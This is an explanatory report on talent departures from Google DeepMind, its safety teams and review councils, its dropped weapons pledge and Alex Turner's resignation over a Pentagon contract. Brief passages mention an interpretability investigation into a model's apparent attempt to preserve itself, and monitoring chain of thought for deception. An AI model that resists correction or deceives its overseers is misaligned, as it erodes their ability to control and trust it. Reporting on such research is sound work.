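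The second deal came in July 2025, after OpenAI's plan to buy the coding start-up Windsurf for about $3 billion fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers to work on coding agents at Google DeepMind. Google took no stake in Windsurf, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company a few days later.

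Google was spending billions on coding specialists through the Windsurf deal in the summer of 2025, which complicates the complaint that it neglected coding at the time. Both accounts can be right, because a new team can build a good coding tool, but the underlying model also needs training data and scarce computing power.

Google also hires senior people through ordinary recruitment. In late 2025 Aaron Saunders, formerly chief technology officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, joined Google DeepMind to lead its hardware engineering.

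### Why people say they leave

Nolan gives the fullest account of why people left, based on three current employees and one former one, all anonymous. They said that cash-rich rivals were making aggressive offers, that people were frustrated at working for a laboratory that had fallen behind, and that some wanted shares in a competitor before it went public. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," one of the four said.

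Equity in a private company may multiply in value by the time the company goes public. Alphabet's share price already reflects a huge, established business, so an award of the same value there has less room to grow, although it is safer and easier to sell. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing by the time Shazeer announced his move, according to 钛媒体. That makes a financial motive plausible, but it does not prove that he left for money.

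All four of Nolan's sources said the technical difficulties and the feeling of having to catch up again had hurt morale. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said people burn out when managers tell them it is always crunch time. The workload was already heavy when Google was ahead. After the launch of Gemini 3 in November 2025, Pichai said on a podcast that "some folks need some sleep", quoted in Briefly's *What's next for Google's AI team?*. The former employee also said Hassabis was not "a very inspiring leader" and compared him unfavourably with Amodei at Anthropic.

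Dean's reasons for leaving seem different. Cade Metz of The New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), wrote that Dean left for venture funding and the chance to run his own company. Metz added that Dean had spoken out against the US government's immigration policy while Google was working more closely with the Trump administration, but did not say that this caused his exit. Pichai said only that Dean wanted to try something new. Independence and money are hard to separate as motives, since the founder of a company with $1.2 billion can choose its research and also owns part of it.

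The evidence about motives is weak for another reason. Three of Nolan's four sources still worked at the laboratory, so they were explaining why other people had left. People who leave also have reasons to be polite in public, especially if, like Dean, they will keep doing business with Google. A few researchers publicly cited Google's military work, but pay, workload and independence are more common explanations for why senior technical staff left.

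### How Google tries to keep people

Google told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies and that it focuses on attracting people who share the lab's mission. It also pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. One engineer said Google had given some staff large retention and equity bonuses, and had raised pay earlier, when Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers.

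A retention award usually pays out over several years, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. A rich competitor can cover that loss with an award of its own. Retention awards also don't reduce long hours, and Nolan's sources said the bonuses had not been enough to offset burnout.

Google also uses non-compete clauses in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that the clauses lasted six months for some of the laboratory's British staff and as long as a year for some senior researchers. The laboratory kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that staff were contacting him in despair about the clauses. Google replied that its contracts followed market standards and it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

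A year-long non-compete clause protects Google even if the researcher still leaves. A leading model can be out of date within months, so what the researcher knows about unreleased models will be old by the time they can use it. But an English court will enforce such a clause only if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests, and California law makes almost all of them void. Google therefore has less power to delay a Gemini engineer in Mountain View than one in London. It is not publicly known whether a non-compete clause delayed any of the researchers who left for Anthropic in 2026.

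### How many people leave?

In May 2025, the venture-capital firm SignalFire published one of the few comparisons of staff movements between laboratories. The firm uses software to assemble career histories from public profiles and other data, then counts who has changed employer. It found that nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. Public profiles can be out of date or incomplete, and SignalFire has a commercial interest in the market for talent because it invests in start-ups and helps them recruit.

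The 11-to-1 ratio is also less dramatic than it sounds, because DeepMind was much larger than Anthropic and had more people who could leave, while Anthropic was growing fast and had more new jobs to fill. The ratio doesn't show how many people moved, since it would be the same for 11 people one way and one the other as for 1,100 and 100.

SignalFire's retention figures are more useful because they show what share of a laboratory's recruits stayed. About 78% of DeepMind's recruits were still there after two years, against 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. DeepMind therefore kept its recruits almost as well as Anthropic, which was supposedly taking DeepMind's staff. However, the figures predate the exits of 2026, and because they cover new recruits, they are of little use in judging whether people who had been there for a decade stayed. Non-compete clauses may also have improved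 DeepMind's result by making it harder to leave.

A list of famous exits doesn't show the departure rate, which is the number of people who left in a given period divided by the average number employed during it. If 500 people leave a laboratory of 5,000 in a year, the rate is 10%, however famous they are. Reporters rarely write about the researchers who stay or the less famous ones who arrive. Friends also tend to leave together, so the departures of Discovery Loop's four founders are closer to one decision than four.

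钛媒体 generalized from a few names when it called the moves of Shazeer, Jumper and Andrej Karpathy evidence of a pattern and described Google as the main source of departing talent. By its own account, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had just joined Anthropic, had never held a post at Google.

Who left still matters for judging how much senior experience the laboratory has lost. Three Gemini technical leads left in seven weeks, which is a serious loss even if almost everyone else stayed.

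## Who leads safety work, and which safety staff have come and gone?

Google DeepMind's technical safety leaders mostly stayed in 2026, unlike Gemini's technical leads. Responsibility and policy staff saw more change. In late August, Google was preparing to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from the laboratory to Google's global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

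### Research, testing and ethics

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team does most of the laboratory's technical AGI safety research, which looks for ways to build powerful AI systems that do what people want and to catch the systems that don't. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, its leaders, Shah and Farquhar (2026), describe it as the laboratory's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. Rohin Shah runs the team, and Neel Nanda leads its research on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, directs the wider area of AI safety and alignment, which has also covered safety training for current Gemini models.

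Before a release, staff test models for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. They follow the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for severe risks from its most advanced models. Shah's team did much of this work in 2024, but Shah and Farquhar write that it is now spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Allan Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance in 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether he still holds that role.

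Helen King was Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility in February 2026, when she and Google's head of trust and safety signed the introduction to the company's annual report on responsible AI, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Her title suggests that she led the 90 people, but it is unclear who leads them now.

Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, leads a team studying how AGI would affect the economy, politics and social relations, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026). In 2020 he argued that the hard part of giving a machine values is deciding who chooses them. Huxiu also reports that his research on flattery, which a model can learn because users reward it with approval, has influenced how Google trains Gemini.

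| Name | Post | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Director, AI safety and alignment | Co-wrote a DeepMind Institute essay published in September 2026 |
| Rohin Shah | Head of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Co-wrote the same essay; named as team leader in July 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | Head of interpretability research | Named as team lead in July 2026 |
| Allan Dafoe | Director, frontier safety and governance | 2025 |
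| Helen King | Vice president, responsibility | February 2026, before the team's move |
| Iason Gabriel | Head of a team on AGI's effects on society | July 2026 |

The evidence for Dragan's role is slightly weaker than it looks. Her title comes from an undated profile, *Anca Dragan*, on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the DeepMind Institute lists her as an author without a title.

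DIGITIMES reported that some employees feared the responsibility team's move would make it less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about access to models. Testers need to use a model well before its release, and a team outside the laboratory depends on the laboratory for that access. The team's new managers are also responsible for Google's lobbying, so an alarming test result may be awkward for them. However, the team no longer reports to the executive who has to release Gemini on time, which could make it easier for the team to object to a release. Google took the opposite approach in 2024, when Pichai moved other responsibility staff into the laboratory.

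### The two safety councils

Google DeepMind has two internal review bodies. According to its website, the Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, co-chaired it with King. Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very powerful systems.

Under the 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework, testers look for signs that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. If they find any, staff write a response plan, which one or both councils, or a separate Google compliance council, must approve. Once a model reaches that level, Google can make it generally available only after a governance body accepts a "safety case", a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. In principle, a council can therefore hold up a release by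 withholding approval.

Neither council is publicly known to have blocked a model. In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after tests suggested it might be nearing the level at which it could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google added safeguards and went ahead, as the framework permits. The councils consist of company insiders, and Google can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. According to Shah and Farquhar, later versions added manipulation as a risk, and also added a class of less severe risks with lighter governance duties.

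The 2026 changes affected the Responsibility and Safety Council more than Legg's council. Ibrahim has changed jobs, and King's staff appear to have moved to another part of Google, so the Responsibility and Safety Council may need new chairs. Legg kept his title. Koray Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions, but Google has not explained what would happen if he wanted to release a model that a council refused to approve.

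### From Legg's small group to Shah's team

Legg championed a small technical safety group at DeepMind in the mid-2010s, when few companies had one. Jan Leike was among its best-known early members. In 2017 he and Legg worked with researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, on a way to train AI from human preferences. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each, and the program learned to predict those choices and act on them. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT.

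Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and became co-leader of its work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. His complaint was about OpenAI, so it is poor evidence of what he thought of DeepMind.

Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. At OpenAI he had proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on getting very capable systems to do what people want even when people struggle to tell what that is (*DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*). A separate Alignment Team studied how to stop a system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Irving left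 in 2024 for what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and became its chief scientist. Work on debate continued, and Shah's AI oversight researchers now spend most of their effort on it.

By February 2025 the two teams had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, according to its job advertisement *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*. Several of its leaders had come from outside. Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021 from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic and then independently. Dragan took charge of AI safety and alignment in early 2024 while keeping her position at Berkeley, where she had co-supervised Shah's doctorate.

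Nanda's interpretability team gave up most of its work on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand, because the technique had mostly disappointed on practical tasks. The team now also builds probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, and has helped Google use them to detect misuse of Gemini. In one investigation, the team found that ambiguous instructions explained a model's apparent attempt to preserve itself.

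Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine-learning systems, left for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. He wrote on his website that DeepMind's leaders did not support the high-impact security and privacy research he wanted to do, and that people at Anthropic shared his concerns about safety. His reasons concerned research and publication, unlike the best-known safety resignation of 2026, which was about weapons.

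### Google's promises about weapons

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out military or intelligence uses of its technology, according to Hassabis. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google gave up the work (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Google then published its first AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge that year not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without human control.

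On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its list of banned AI uses. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited worldwide competition for leadership in AI. The new principles instead call for human oversight, respect for international law and human rights, and benefits that substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis later said in an interview that nothing about the principles had changed. That claim is hard to accept, because Google replaced a ban that outsiders could check with a judgement it makes itself.

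Google's military work then grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a Gemini-based platform to all defence personnel, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for unclassified work, IBTimes UK reported. In April Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar deals, according to Nolan. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products.

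### Alex Turner's resignation

Alex Turner, a research scientist on the safety team for more than two years, left on 9 June 2026 because of the military contract. Turner (2026) describes his attempts to prevent it at length in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He began in January by trying to stop Google selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, after federal officers shot dead two people. Google told critics of those sales that the agencies used ordinary commercial services. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, Turner shifted his focus to the military contract.

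Turner thought executives would ignore a hundred departing engineers but might listen to one who was hard to replace, so he focused on Dean. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google Research signed his petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March he persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times later reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. Senior managers told Turner that Google would never accept a contract for all lawful uses, but he circulated a memo explaining why he expected it to give in.

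Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page alternative. He proposed contract terms forbidding the use of AI to choose targets without human control or to profile people indiscriminately, and a seven-member body to review contracts. Google's cloud division would have two seats, and the chief scientist would choose the members. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but a yearly report to all the company's AI staff would have to disclose it if they did.

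On 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Two weeks later Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer. In April, Turner learned of the signed contract from a group chat. He says Google never announced it internally.

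Turner also asked for help outside Google. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed at a conference to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee he chairs. Turner says the association promised to poll its members but didn't.

Turner concluded that well-meaning executives with "a seat at the table" are no substitute for enforceable rules. Hassabis had told his biographer that he came to prefer building trust within Google, and being present when safety decisions arose, to a formal structure that did not depend on trust. Turner replied that Hassabis had been present for the decision on the Pentagon deal and that the contract still contained no binding limits. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter article by Turner, calls for binding contracts, independent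 auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. He thinks the signers of the 2018 pledge should explain how they can stay, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or resign.

Turner also raised an objection closer to his own research. Safety staff can look for deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The technical arrangements are secret, but Turner guesses that the military will run Gemini on computers cut off from Google, where nobody trained to do this would be watching.

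Turner describes his own campaign first-hand and names the people he approached, but his claims about other people's private conduct are less reliable. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least some binding terms, but Google could have refused to concede anything. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal; he hoped Google would then withdraw. He also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, but he argues that reviewers can reject a project only if they know its purpose, and that under the April contract they may never learn it.

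Dean left in August. Turner added a note praising him for honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account.

### The open letter and the union

More than 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at the laboratory, signed an open letter to Pichai about the classified work. Nolan writes that they signed it after the deal and asked him to reconsider. Turner, who signed the letter, counts over 600 names. He says it came just before news of the deal broke and asked Pichai to refuse all classified contracts. He is probably more accurate about the timing, since he was there, and the number of signatures may have grown.

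In May some of the London staff began a campaign for union recognition. Nolan calls it the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI laboratory, and traces the anger behind it to the change in the AI Principles. Recognition would require Google to negotiate with the union over pay, hours and holidays, but not to give it a say over military contracts. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides have disagreed about which employees the union would represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

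Hassabis defended military work by arguing that Google has to cooperate with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner answered that Google could cooperate with them and still refuse particular uses.

### Those who stayed

Turner knew of only one other person who resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a security director for Google's Android system who did not work at the laboratory. Mayrhofer wrote that he was a pacifist and would not work for militaries "engaging in offensive warfare", as quoted in eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the laboratory, criticised the deal as harshly as Turner did, calling its restrictions "meaningless weasel words", but still worked there in August.

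Shah's team was recruiting in London and San Francisco a month after Turner left. Farquhar and Shah (2026) told applicants in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team had significant support from leadership and access to unreleased knowledge and computing power that few outsiders could match. They did not discuss the Pentagon contract. They wrote that they preferred producing evidence to advocacy, which may help explain why the team as a whole took no public position.

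Shah's view of the technical problem also gives him a reason to stay. In December 2025 he told podcast host Rob Wiblin that he expects to see problems coming and that researchers can already practise on many of them. If he is right, safety staff who work alongside Gemini's developers can fix faults as they appear. Turner's objection, however, concerns uses of Gemini that those staff would never see.

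The share of safety staff who have left is hard to estimate because Google DeepMind has not published a full count. In August 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment Team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, but it gave no headcount. The responsibility team has 90 members, in a laboratory that employs thousands, and does different work from Shah's researchers. Some former members of Shah's team now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or the AI Security Institute, so their departures were a greater loss to the laboratory than to safety research as a whole.
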